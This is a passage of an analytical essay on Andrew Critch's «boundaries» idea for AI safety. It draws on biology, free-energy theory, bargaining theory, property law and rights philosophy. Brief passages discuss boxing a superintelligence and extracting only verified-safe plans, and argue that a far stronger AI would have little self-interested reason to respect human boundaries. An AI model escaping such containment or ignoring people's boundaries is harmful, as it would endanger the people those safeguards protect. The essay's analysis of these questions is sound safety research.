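A decade later, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, derived the limits of survival from the glider's own organisation, written out as 352 interlocking processes. Biologists who model cells usually set such limits by hand instead, for instance by declaring a cell dead when some chemical falls below a chosen level. When the next ring of cells out is included, only about 0.13% of the arrangements that contain a glider still contain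 one a step later. Gaul extended the analysis in a 2025 thesis to automata in which each cell responds to a larger neighbourhood.

This is the most encouraging result in the tradition for the safety proposal, because it shows that the question of what would destroy a thing can have an exact answer that doesn't depend on an observer's preferences, at least once someone has picked out the thing. But the glider's boundary is a poor membrane. Battle objects that it cannot contain the glider or protect it from outside disruption, and Beer's own percentages support the objection. The boundary is closer to a list of conditions for survival, for which Miyazono wanted the separate word "margins". In *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality* (2024), Kliska and Nehaniv question whether a self-producing system needs a spatial boundary at all. If it doesn't, a machine that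 guarded only membranes would fail to protect some living things.

### Friston's blankets

Karl Friston's free energy principle starts from persistence and not from chemistry. Friston divides the world into internal, sensory, active and external states, which correspond to Critch's interior, passive boundary, active boundary and environment. The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket, so the interior and the environment are independent once both are known:

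p(V, E | A, P) = p(V | A, P) × p(E | A, P)

Friston claims that anything that persists as a distinct thing has a Markov blanket. If every outside state acted directly on every inside state, nothing would distinguish the thing from its surroundings, and it would disperse like a drop of ink in water. He adds that such a thing keeps returning to a limited range of states, which are therefore its probable states. The surprise of a state is −log₂ p, where p is its probability, so a state that the thing occupies half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and one that it occupies a thousandth of the time has a surprise of about 10 bits. Being on a riverbank is a very surprising state for a fish. On this account, continuing to exist means keeping surprise low on average.

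A creature cannot calculate its surprise directly, because that would require knowing every possible cause of its sensations. It can instead reduce free energy, which is never smaller than surprise. Free energy equals surprise plus a measure of how far the beliefs about the environment implicit in the creature's internal state differ from those its sensations warrant. The creature can lower free energy by revising its beliefs or by acting. For example, a thirsty animal can correct its belief about where the water is, or it can walk to the water and drink.

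The Markov blanket equation alone is not enough to support this account. Rosas and colleagues point out that it treats inside and outside symmetrically and describes a single moment, so it cannot show which way influence runs. Friston's school therefore adds equations of motion in which the environment never acts directly on the interior or on the active states. Rosas and colleagues also credit Nathaniel Virgo with noticing that the equation rules out old memories, meaning information about the outside that the interior keeps after the boundary has lost it. Critch's definition of infiltration allows for such memories.

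Persistence is also a much weaker condition than self-production. Pebbles persist, so the free energy principle gives them Markov blankets too, and having a blanket therefore doesn't distinguish living things from other things that last. Whether the principle identifies boundaries at all is disputed. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, distinguishes Pearl's blankets, which are tools for analysis, from Friston's, which are supposed to be real boundaries.

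### Boundaries inside boundaries

Blankets can nest. Other cells can affect a cell only through its sensory states, and it can affect them only through its active states, so anyone studying the tissue can ignore the cell's interior. If we treat each cell as a single unit, the cells that stand between the rest of the body and the world, such as those of the skin, eyes and muscles, together form the organism's blanket. Treating each organism as a unit likewise gives a group's blanket. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, argue that the mind's boundary is nested in this way and sometimes includes objects outside the body.

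With so many candidates, a yes-or-no test for being an individual becomes awkward. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, replace it with amounts. They regard an individual as something that carries information from its own past into its future. Write S for a candidate system, E for its environment and S′ for the system one step later. The present tells us I(S′; S, E) bits about S′, and that total splits in two ways:

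I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

Three of these terms measure different kinds of individuality. The organismal measure, I(S′; S), is the information that the system's present state alone gives about its next state. The colonial measure, I(S′; S | E), is the information the system's present state adds once the environment is known. The driven measure, I(S′; E | S), is the information the environment adds once the system's present state is known. It is high for something like a whirlpool, which lasts only while the current drives it.

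One-bit toy systems show how the three can differ. S and E are independent fair coins in the first three rows, and they always match in the last.

| How the next state arises | Organismal | Colonial | Driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| S′ copies S | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| S′ copies E | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| S′ is 1 if S and E differ | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| S′ copies S, and S always equals E | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

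These are extreme cases. If the system in the first row copies itself wrongly 10% of the time, its organismal and colonial scores fall from 1 bit to 0.53. Individuality therefore comes in degrees, and a lichen or an ant colony can score high on one measure and low on another. The formulas don't require a physical boundary, so something without one can also count as an individual.

The driven measure is closely related to Critch's infiltration. If S consists of Critch's interior and active boundary, and everything else counts as environment, the driven measure equals the information that arrives through the passive boundary plus the infiltration. Krakauer and colleagues thus add together two quantities that Critch wants to keep separate. An animal that sees a lot could have the same score as one that is being invaded, so the measure helps to find individuals but is little help in detecting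 whether anything is violating them.

### Cells that join into a larger self

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, studies how boundaries move. Neighbouring animal cells can connect through gap junctions, channels that run from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. A signalling molecule that arrives from outside normally has to bind to a receptor on the surface, so the cell can treat it as coming from outside. But the cell can't distinguish ions that come through a gap junction from its own. In Levin's account, cells that share signals this way can no longer tell what happened to them from what happened to their neighbours, and they begin to act as one larger unit.

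His group's work on flatworms tests part of this. When a planarian flatworm is cut into pieces, each piece regrows into a whole worm, so the cells in a middle section with no head or tail must determine which end grows the head. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) briefly put such sections in octanol, which blocks gap junctions. About a quarter grew a head at each end. The others grew into normal-looking worms, as if the drug had failed on them.

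The researchers then cut the normal-looking worms again, in plain water, and about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads. The drug had altered all the worms, including those that looked normal. Their stem cells were distributed normally and key genes that mark head and tail had normal activity, but the pattern of electrical voltage across their bodies was different. When the researchers reset the voltage, later pieces grew one head again.

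The experiment is good evidence that the cells jointly store a plan for the body, in a pattern that no single cell contains. The evidence that this makes them a "self" is weaker, partly because octanol affects cells in other ways and partly because "self" is Levin's interpretation. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) makes the interpretation more precise with the "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of the largest goal that a system can pursue. A goal here is only a state that the system steers towards, as a thermostat does. A single cell's goals cover microns and minutes, while joined cells can have goals as large as a limb.

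Pezzulo and Levin's best example is an older experiment on newts, whose kidney tubules are normally rings of eight to ten cells. Newts bred with extra copies of their genome have larger cells, so fewer make up each ring. When the cells are enormous, a single one bends around itself and leaves the usual hole in the middle. The resulting tubule is the same even though the number of cells and the mechanism have changed, much as a cell keeps its organisation while its molecules change.

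If Levin is right, it is harder to decide whose boundary to protect. Two cells joined by gap junctions leak into each other, so by Critch's measure each has a poor boundary unless the channels count as sense organs, while the tissue as a whole has a good one. Levin regards cancer as the reverse process, in which a cell disconnects from its neighbours and treats the rest of the body as its environment, so a machine that protected every cell's boundary equally would also protect the tumour.

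### What Critch kept and what he changed

Critch kept the four-way split and the idea that a living system acts to stay the kind of system it is. He dropped the requirement that the system produce its own boundary, so his formulas also fit the pebble. Restoring that requirement would exclude the pebble, but it would also exclude most of his examples beyond the cell and the skin, because families buy their fences, and software companies supply firewalls.

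Varela's broader category of autonomous systems might help. Whitaker explains that the parts of such a system regenerate their own network of interactions and mark it off from the background, but need not produce one another. A family or a country could qualify. The cybernetician Stafford Beer, who wrote a preface to Maturana and Varela's essay, went further, claiming that firms, hospitals and countries are autopoietic. Maturana and Varela left that question open. The biological argument is therefore much stronger for cells and bodies than for social groups.

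Critch argues that organisms settle for what is good enough and do not minimise surprise. Friston's defenders can fairly reply that Friston defines surprise by what is typical for the organism. If a lizard habitually settles for a mediocre basking spot, mediocre spots are unsurprising for it, and the mathematics describes it as well as it would describe a perfectionist. But a principle that fits every habit rules out very little. The reply also doesn't answer Critch's other objection, that an organism can stay typical without continuing to function as a decision maker, like a prisoner whose days are perfectly predictable.

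### Why a boundary should command respect

A perfect account of which boundaries are real would not explain why anyone should respect them. Tapeworms and malaria parasites make and repair their own boundaries as well as people do. Animals live by breaking into other organisms and digesting them, and viruses use a cell's own receptors to enter it. Natural selection explains why membranes are common, but it has also favoured ways of breaching them, such as teeth.

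Maturana and Varela did draw one moral conclusion, that biology can no longer justify sacrificing individuals for the good of the species or of society. They reached it because they define life by the organisation of the individual and treat reproduction as secondary. This removes an excuse for violating boundaries but gives no positive reason to respect them. Maturana (1970), in *Biology of Cognition*, had already concluded that "no absolute system of values is possible" and that each person has to choose a frame of reference. The two reported that they did not fully agree on the ethical and political implications of autopoiesis, and declined to discuss them further.

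## The case from bargaining: homes, property and borders as fallback positions

Bargaining theory gives a reason to respect boundaries that doesn't depend on any moral premise. What two parties agree to depends on what each would have if the talks failed. If either can wreck the other's home, the agreement will favour whoever can do more damage, and both will spend money on weapons and walls. Bargaining theorists usually treat each party's fallback as a fixed number, and Critch began his sequence by asking what keeps it fixed. In ordinary life the boundary of a home often does, because people who dislike an offer can go home and the other party won't follow them inside to continue the dispute.

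### Too many possible outcomes

Game theorists usually predict behaviour by looking for an equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. When the same players meet repeatedly, there are far too many equilibria to support a prediction. The results that show this are called folk theorems because people in the field knew them before anyone published a proof.

Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Bob, can each help or cheat every week. If both help, each gains 3, and if both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Two patient neighbours can keep helping forever if each would respond to any cheating by cheating from then on. But the same threat can support an arrangement in which Ann helps every week and Bob helps every other week. Ann then averages 1.5 and Bob 4. Ann accepts this because 1.5 is better than the 1 she would get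 if both cheated for good.

In general, almost any division can last as long as each player gets more than the least the other could force on them. That minimum depends partly on boundaries. If Ann has a strong fence and her own well, Bob can't leave her with as little, so some arrangements that exploit her are no longer equilibria. Letting the players talk and make commitments doesn't remove the problem, since a similar theorem covers that case.

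### What a fallback is worth

Bargaining theorists try to single out one outcome from the many. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, described two ways to do it. One can list the properties that a reasonable solution should have and show that only one solution has them all, or one can model the negotiation itself as a game. The Nash solution, as economists now call it, is the outcome that makes the product of the two parties' gains as large as possible:

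maximise (x − d₁) × (y − d₂)

Here x and y are what Ann and Bob receive, and d₁ and d₂ are their fallbacks, which together make up the disagreement point.

Suppose Ann and Bob can produce 10 by working together, and each has 2 at home otherwise. If Ann receives x, Bob receives 10 − x, and the product of their gains over these fallbacks is (x − 2)(8 − x). It is largest at x = 5, so they split the 10 equally. Now suppose Bob can destroy what Ann has at home, at no cost to himself. The fallbacks become 0 for Ann and 2 for Bob, the product becomes x(8 − x), and the best x is 4. Bob gets 6 without destroying anything, because his ability to do so is enough to lower Ann's fallback.

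For a sum of 10, the general rule is

x = 5 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

so every unit of Ann's fallback that Bob can credibly threaten is worth half a unit to him.

The main rival to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of their greatest possible gain. The two agree in both versions of the example, but they can differ. If the fallbacks are 2 and 2 and Ann has no use for more than 5, the Nash solution still gives 5 and 5. Ann's greatest possible gain is now 3 and Bob's is 6, so Kalai–Smorodinsky gives her 4 and him 6. Which solution is fairer is disputed, but both require someone to specify the disagreement point first.

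The standard axioms of utility theory don't mark any outcome as the point at which a player has gained nothing. They fix a player's utilities only up to a change of scale and starting point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different zeros.

### Pricing the threat

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends his bargaining theory to situations where the parties can threaten each other, so their fallback positions depend on the threats they choose. Each party first commits to a threat, and then both state their demands. If the demands are incompatible, both carry out their threats, and the result is the disagreement point.

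Under the formula above, Bob gets more when d₂ − d₁ is larger, so he will accept damage to himself as long as it does more damage to Ann. If he can destroy her 2 by giving up 1 of his own, the fallbacks become 0 for Ann and 1 for Bob, and he gets 5.5.

Nash's model depends on commitment. Once the talks have failed, Bob has no reason to spend 1 on destroying Ann's home, and she may guess that he won't. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, study an indefinitely repeated game in which the parties can sign contracts and enforcing threats is much less of a problem. They also formalise a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue for choosing among the equilibria of his own game. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, treated commitment as a matter of tactics, with each side watching the other and considering the expectations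 its own actions create. He thought the same analysis covered both the threat of massive retaliation and taking the right of way from a taxi.

So economists had a theory of bargaining without fixed fallbacks, and the gap Critch identified is narrower than he suggests in his post. The theory gives the value of a threat but does not rule any threat out.

The same is true of the "coco" (cooperative-competitive) solution, which Adam and Ehud Kalai proposed. The players split equally the most they could make together, and then the weaker gives the stronger half of the lead the stronger would have if each tried only to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. Ann and Bob could make 10 together, so each starts with 5. If they fought, Bob could destroy Ann's home without losing anything himself and finish 2 ahead, so Ann gives him 1. The coco solution therefore gives Ann 4 and Bob 6, as Nash's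 threat game does.

Coco also assumes transferable utility, meaning players can compensate each other in something like money. Critch distrusted this assumption because nobody knows how to compare one person's utility with another's. John Wentworth replied that this comparison is unnecessary if the sums are small enough that each player's utility rises in proportion to money. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the sums are enormous in the most important games, such as when superintelligent machines decide what to do with the universe's resources. Wentworth guessed that a weaker condition would be enough, but he hadn't checked.

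Kokotajlo's objection applies to smaller cases too. Few people would value a second kidney at twice the price of the first, and no payment compensates someone for being killed. Transferable utility is a reasonable assumption in a dispute over a used car, but not in one over bodies or homes, the boundaries that matter most.

### A rule against threats

If threats affect the price, everyone wants better threats. Suppose that Ann and Bob can each pay 0.5 before the talks for the means to destroy the other's home. Their final results, with Ann's first, are:

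| | Bob doesn't arm | Bob arms |
|---|---|---|
| Ann doesn't arm | 5, 5 | 4, 5.5 |
| Ann arms | 5.5, 4 | 4.5, 4.5 |

Each does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and end up with 4.5 instead of 5. A rule that put homes off limits would leave each 0.5 better off. This is the best form of the bargaining case, because it makes respect for boundaries something self-interested parties would choose.

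To find such protection, Critch suggests first checking whether each party already has a physical boundary strong enough to retreat behind. If not, a social convention may protect one. Failing that, he asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a "veil of ignorance", before they knew which of them would be stronger. Ann and Bob would have agreed, since arming leaves the two of them worse off on average in every cell of the table.

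This argument depends heavily on the veil, though. If only Bob can arm, he gets 5.5 with weapons and 5 without, and once he knows this he has no selfish reason to accept the rule. If he no longer needs Ann's help to produce the 10, as AI might no longer need people's help once it does most of the economy's work, there is no joint gain left to bargain over. Bargaining therefore gives people a good reason to build respect for boundaries into an AI while they still have more power than it does, but it gives a much stronger AI little reason to adopt that respect by itself.

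Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on Critch's first post, described how parties bargain over boundaries. In his account, they first try to strike a bargain that leaves every boundary intact. If they fail, the encounter escalates from trade towards conflict, and they try again from behind tighter, less comfortable boundaries. Two countries in a trade dispute might go on to block each other's ports and then fight over a border province, with a chance to settle at each step. The last stage is a situation so unfamiliar that one party can no longer judge which outcomes are good for it. Nesov thought that failed AI alignment would leave humanity in that situation, and so would an AI that ignored people's boundaries to build an ideal world.

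Nash's formula creates a problem for this ladder, because intermediate boundaries change the terms only if at least one party expects them to hold. Suppose the first breach shrinks the available total from 10 to 6, and total conflict would leave Ann with 0 and Bob with 2. A bargain after the breach would then give Ann 2 and Bob 4. If both foresee this, those figures become their fallbacks in the original talks, which end with 4 for Ann and 6 for Bob. Bob's lead of 2 in total conflict thus carries back to the original talks.

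A boundary also limits what the other side knows. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms*, a forum post from May 2023, adapts an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The seller of a used computer wants between $500 and $800, and the buyer will pay between $400 and $600, so they might settle on $550. A buyer who can tell from the seller's face that $550 is a pleasant surprise will push for less. The seller's fallback hasn't changed, but it gives the seller less bargaining power once the buyer can see it.

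### Merging what people want

An alternative to bargaining is to combine everyone's preferences into a single scale and maximise that. When a reader commenting on Critch's essay *Acausal normalcy* (2023) asked why advanced civilisations wouldn't simply merge their utility functions, Critch answered that they would first have to decide how. The economist John Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities, while Nash's solution multiplies gains.

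The difference between adding and multiplying utilities matters when somebody exaggerates. Suppose Bob counts each unit he receives as 3 and Ann counts hers as 1. The sum is largest when Bob takes all 10. If Ann receives x units, the product is (x − 2) × 3(8 − x), which still peaks at x = 5, because multiplying by 3 scales the whole curve by the same factor. Garrabrant has suggested that adding is like having no boundary between people and multiplying is like having one. Critch concluded that handling boundaries is more fundamental than handling utilities. The example partly supports him. The product protects Ann from Bob's exaggeration, but not from his threats, because those change the fallback.

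### Would respect emerge by itself?

Parties can follow an unwritten rule if each can guess it. Schelling explained this with focal points, the outcomes that people choose because each expects the others to expect them. Two people who have to meet in Paris tomorrow but cannot contact each other to arrange a time or place will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. An army willing to stop somewhere is more likely to stop at a river than two miles beyond it.

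In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch conjectures that boundaries are focal points for living things in general, and that standard ways of respecting them tend to emerge in "fairly arbitrary colonies of living systems". He reasons that observers can agree on a boundary more easily than on most preferences. He called the idea "speculation, but I think there's a theorem here".

Nobody seems to have proved such a theorem in the four years since. Ann and Bob's weekly game shows why it would be hard. Repeated meetings can make either mutual respect or exploitation stable, so a proof would have to show why a colony ends up with mutual respect. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms* offers an informal explanation. Some poker players trick others into revealing information, for example by pretending to match a bet without putting in the full amount. If a table tolerates this, the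 honest players leave for a better one, so honest tables grow while the others shrink. This is plausible for poker, where leaving is easy. But it assumes that everyone has somewhere to go, and that is the protection the conjecture was supposed to explain.

*Acausal normalcy* extends the conjecture to civilisations that could never exchange a signal. Some decision theorists think such civilisations could still cooperate, because each could work out what the other would do and act accordingly. Critch argues that they would do better to agree on general norms than to make one-to-one trades, and that they could reach that agreement by reasoning about which norms other reasoners would support. He expects respect for boundaries to be among them. He thinks "You should get my consent before entering my home" is a more likely norm than following each season's fashions. He also argues that one company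 shouldn't have unlimited access to another's bank accounts, and that aliens should obtain humanity's consent in some form before visiting Earth.

Critch left the full argument for another time, and warned that AI systems would probably not discover these norms and obey them automatically. A reviewer of the essay thought the role of boundaries was somewhat plausible but far from clear, and that Critch had offered little compelling mathematics for it. The reviewer also doubted that civilisations with little to fear from others would care, and noted that humans might not be advanced enough to count as parties to the agreement.

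In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch (2026) asks what answer a large, varied population of civilisations would give to a moral question if all of them were trying to give the most common answer. His main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as violating another agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. He argues that anything that makes plans needs some stable control over resources, and that a civilisation that endorsed theft would waste a great deal on guarding them. Because this argument is short, most civilisations would find it and expect the others to have found it, which makes "stealing is bad" the focal answer. Critch calls the general principle "theorem-like", but admits that he can't rule out a longer argument for the opposite answer. He also separates recognising a norm from following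 it, so a civilisation could know that stealing is bad and still steal.

Readers of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* raised two main objections. The first was that the question about stealing lumps together theft from one's own group and theft from outsiders, when many groups would condemn only theft from their own. Critch replied that groups are themselves members of larger systems, where the same reasoning applies. The second came from a reader who routinely shuts down his AI coding agents and takes back their resources. He imagined a civilisation of countless such agents under one central intelligence, which might see nothing wrong with theft or might never think about it. Critch suggested that if the takeovers were frequent enough, the larger system would be the real agent and the boundary should go around it.

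He may be right about coding agents, but the reply makes the conjecture very hard to refute, because wherever theft is routine, one can say that somebody drew the boundary in the wrong place. In the same discussion, Critch wrote that persisting agents have norms of respect for their boundaries "almost tautologically". If the claim is nearly a tautology, it can't be evidence that a new and powerful agent will respect others' boundaries.

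### Property, borders and firms

Human societies have had to decide in detail what protecting a fallback means. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways in which the law protects something that belongs to a person. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take it without asking if they pay a value that a court sets. (For some things, such as a person's freedom, the law forbids even a willing sale.)

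Suppose Ann's garden is worth 4 to her and 10 to Bob, and a court would value it at 3. Under a property rule, her fallback is to keep the garden. A sale creates a gain of 6, and if they split it equally, Bob pays her 7. Under a liability rule, Bob's fallback is to take the garden and pay 3, so she can't get more than 3. If the garden were worth only 3.5 to Bob, he could still threaten to take it, and under the Nash solution Ann would pay him 0.75 not to.

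Critch's notion of respect, which depends on the consent of whoever is inside, resembles a property rule. Legal systems also use liability rules, because getting consent is sometimes impractical. A driver imposes a small risk on every pedestrian and can't ask them all, so the law allows driving and makes drivers pay for the injuries they cause. An AI that applied a property rule to every boundary, however slight the effect, would have trouble driving a car. Governments take land for railways and compensate the owners, because the last owner on the route could otherwise demand most of the railway's value. Whether compensation can ever make up for missing consent is a central question in Robert Nozick's theory of rights.

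International law comes close to Critch's proposal. The United Nations Charter forbids both threatening and using force against a state's territory, and under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty obtained by such a threat is void. Both rules protect a state's fallback position from threats made to win concessions. The Charter makes exceptions for self-defence against an armed attack and for force authorised by the Security Council. In 2005 the UN's members accepted that they might act together, through the Council, when a government manifestly fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes.

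These exceptions exist partly because some boundaries lie inside others. A border that keeps out foreign armies can also shelter a government that is killing its own citizens, and respecting that border then leaves the citizens' own boundaries undefended. Bargaining theory doesn't settle which boundary should give way. Boundaries are also hard to enforce. Critch observes that wars between states are almost entirely about existing borders that somebody has crossed and where the new ones will be.

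The boundaries of firms are harder to find. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organising one more task internally would cost as much as buying the same service on the market. On that account, cheaper communication can move a firm's boundary without any physical change. The firm's legal boundary may be in a different place if it relies on contractors or owns subsidiaries.

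An extreme case is a company whose staff all work from home on rented servers. Its only physical membranes are its employees' skins. Its boundary consists of contracts, passwords and a bank account, and access controls like those Mark Miller works on can enforce part of it. Critch's definition allows boundaries that aren't regions of space, but this one would score badly on infiltration, because each employee's head is part of the company's interior and also takes in news, family arguments and perhaps the business of a second employer. Counting all that as legitimate input would mean treating every employee's eyes and ears as the company's own.

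### Lines that people draw

Most of these boundaries depend on human decisions. A surveyor could have put the garden fence a metre to the left, and a court could have treated the contractors as employees. Even where the legal boundary is clear, people may not treat it as a boundary. The legal scholars Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith argue that property works as a simple message to everyone to keep out. Blomley, in *The Boundaries of Property*, tested this against what gardeners in Vancouver told him. He found that the message could be complex and ambiguous, and that people's moral intuitions about boundaries did not always favour exclusion. An AI that assumed every garden edge meant "keep out" could therefore misread what neighbours expect of each other.

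This is a serious objection to Critch, who wanted to keep boundaries distinct from social norms. Evan Miyazono accepted much of it in a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue between Lakin and Dalrymple. He thought that some boundaries, such as the one around a human body, have a single intuitive location, while others, including those of property and municipalities, could be drawn in several places and vary with local culture, custom and law. He saw this as partly an advantage, because developers could build systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects, which would be easier than enforcing a new set derived from theory.

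Miyazono's answer works well for bargaining. A fallback has to be stable and known to both sides, and a line in a land registry can be both without being natural. It can be a better focal point than a natural feature, because the registry records exactly where it is.

An AI that took its boundaries from the law would inherit whatever is wrong with the law. In disputed territory such as Kashmir, two states' laws put the border in different places, and adopting either means taking a side. In the American South before 1865, the law protected a slaveholder's property but gave almost no protection to an enslaved person's body, so an AI that followed it would have helped return people who escaped. Miyazono's suggestion works better for fences and city limits than for bodies, and he guessed that boundaries that emerge without any legal choice might be enough for protecting life.

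## The case from rights: side constraints, the harm principle and non-aggression

The law can protect the wrong boundaries, as it did under slavery, so an AI's designers need another way to decide which ones deserve protection. Philosophers who write about rights offer one. They hold that nobody may do certain things to a person, even for the sake of a better result, and some of them describe these limits as a boundary around the person. Unlike the bargaining argument, theirs doesn't weaken when one party becomes much stronger than the other. But it influences only those who accept it, so designers can use it to decide which boundaries an AI should respect, though not to predict how a powerful AI will behave.

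### Mill on harm

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force or social pressure to control a person only to prevent harm to others. Philosophers call this the harm principle. A person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to compel him. Mill wrote that "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." An AI that followed the principle could warn a smoker about lung cancer but couldn't lock away his cigarettes.

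Harming someone and crossing a boundary often go together, but either can happen without the other. A shop that wins all of a rival's customers harms the rival without crossing any boundary, while a burglar who looks round a house and leaves everything as it was crosses a boundary and may do no harm. Mill also thought that people can cause harm by doing nothing, and that society may therefore compel them to testify in court, help defend the country and sometimes save a life.

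Mill's protection of the individual is also conditional. He based it on utility, in the broad sense of people's permanent interests, rather than on abstract rights, because he thought people gain more by letting each other live as they choose. He excluded children and whole societies that he considered backward, for which he thought despotism legitimate if it improved them. Until people can learn from free discussion, he wrote, they can only obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they are lucky enough to find one. This exception would be dangerous in an AI much more capable than any human, because the AI could put all of humanity in the same category.

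### Nozick's side constraints

The American philosopher Robert Nozick wanted a limit that didn't depend on anyone's estimate of what would be best. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a line around each person that encloses their "moral space". Other people may not cross it without that person's voluntary consent. Critch's distinction between crossing and violating a boundary is very similar.

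Nozick treats rights as side constraints, or limits on which acts a person may choose. People may pursue any goal within those limits, but they may not violate one person's rights to stop others from violating more. He rejects a "utilitarianism of rights", which would aim for as few violations of such boundaries as possible. In his example, a mob is killing and burning its way through part of a town, and punishing an innocent man for the crime that enraged the mob would calm it. Minimising violations would then require somebody to punish him.

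The two views can give an AI opposite instructions. Suppose a gang plans to break into five homes tonight. The police could catch the gang first by watching its garage, but the only window that overlooks the garage belongs to a woman who has no connection to the gang and refuses to let anyone in. An AI could break into her home and install a camera, which would mean one break-in instead of five. An AI told never to violate a boundary would leave her alone, while an AI told to minimise violations would break in. The count is also one against five if the gang means to kill five people and the AI can stop it only by killing her.

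A minimising AI wouldn't need to be sure that the gang would strike. The number of violations it expects is five times the probability of a strike, so it would break in whenever it put that probability above 20%. It would also search a hundred homes if it expected this to prevent 101 break-ins. How far it respected any one person's boundary would depend on its forecasts of what everyone else was about to do.

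Supporters of boundaries have proposed both minimising violations and treating them as a constraint on action. Dalrymple proposed to score his night watchman by the violations that anyone suffered, which made it a minimiser. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* records that in August 2023 he wanted to keep a superintelligence in a box and extract only plans that verifiably met certain safety criteria. One criterion was "not violating the natural boundaries of humans", which sounds like a constraint. In the comments, a critic argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical. A supporter replied by wondering whether the theory needed a rule to "minimize net boundary violations", but backed away from the idea because it came too close to utilitarianism.

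An AI under side constraints could also follow a rule between these two, because a ban on aggression doesn't rule out defence. It would defend people's boundaries and use force only against those who threaten them. It could block the burglars at each of the five doors, but it couldn't enter the woman's house. Nozick describes cases where this rule is hard to apply. In one, an aggressor throws an innocent man down a well at somebody who can survive only by destroying the falling man with a ray gun. In another, aggressors strap innocent people to the front of a tank so that nobody can hit the tank without hitting them. Nozick leaves these cases open, but says that any view that makes non-aggression central must resolve them at some point. He also hoped to avoid asking whether side constraints give way when violating one would prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". People who work on AI safety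 can't avoid that question, because they are trying to prevent catastrophes.

### The separateness of persons

Nozick expected readers to find side constraints irrational, because they forbid a violation even when it would prevent more violations. He answers that people are separate. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain for themselves later. When one person suffers for the sake of five others, the five benefit by using that person, and there is no larger being that both makes the sacrifice and gains from it.

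The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that a utilitarian need not believe in any larger being, and can start from the principle that it is rational to minimise costs wherever they fall. The dentist's patient is then the special case in which one person bears all the costs. To resist this, Nozick has to claim that costs and benefits can be balanced only within a life. That may show that nobody has a reason to sacrifice herself for strangers, but not that strangers wrong her by imposing the sacrifice.

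Nozick argues that sacrificing a person to benefit others fails to respect her as a separate person with only one life. Many people find this convincing, but it is a moral judgement that an observer could not measure. Even if Critch is right that several observers can locate the same boundary by counting bits, they could still disagree about whether it is wrong to violate it once to save five others.

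### Non-aggression

Many libertarians summarise their politics in the non-aggression principle. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, in *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle* (2013), states it as the claim that aggression against the person or property of others is always wrong, where aggression means using or threatening physical violence. George H. Smith prefers a different formulation in his five-part reply, *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*.

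Two of Zwolinski's objections to the non-aggression principle apply almost unchanged to AI boundaries. The first is that fraud involves no physical violence, so the principle doesn't forbid selling a fake Renoir as a real one. Critch's measure of infiltration also misses lies. The second is that nobody can identify an aggressor without first knowing who owns what. If B clubs A as A crosses a field, B looks like the aggressor, but on the libertarian view A may be the aggressor if B owns the field and A had no permission to cross it. In *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle* (2016), Zwolinski concludes that the principle is really about protecting property rights. An AI that defended boundaries would likewise need a theory of whose boundaries count, and where they run, before it could tell attack from defence.

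### Risk and compensation

One could try to build a side constraint into software that maximises a score by giving the AI's own violations an infinite penalty. Nozick mentions this device in a footnote and calls it gimmicky. It would also paralyse the AI, because any act with the slightest chance of causing a violation would have an infinite expected penalty. A very large finite penalty avoids that problem, but the AI would again be minimising violations, so it would commit one today to prevent five that it foresaw itself committing next week.

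So a rule against violations needs a companion rule about risk. Zwolinski borrows an example from the economist David Friedman, in which someone loads one bullet into a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a stranger's head and pulls the trigger. The non-aggression principle seems to allow only two answers. Either imposing a risk is aggression only if it causes harm, so the gunman does nothing wrong when the gun doesn't fire, or imposing a risk is always aggression, so nobody may drive, since driving puts others at risk.

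Nozick considers a cutoff based on expected harm. An act would violate a person's rights if

p × H ≥ v,

where p is the probability of the harm, H is its size and v is some fixed value. But natural-rights theorists believe that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so v can't be higher than the harm of losing a penny. Suppose a death counts as much as losing $10 million, or a billion pennies. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody then reaches the cutoff, and a driver who overtakes a cyclist may well exceed it. Raising v would permit the driving, but also petty theft. Nozick admitted that it was difficult to imagine a principled way for his tradition to draw the line.

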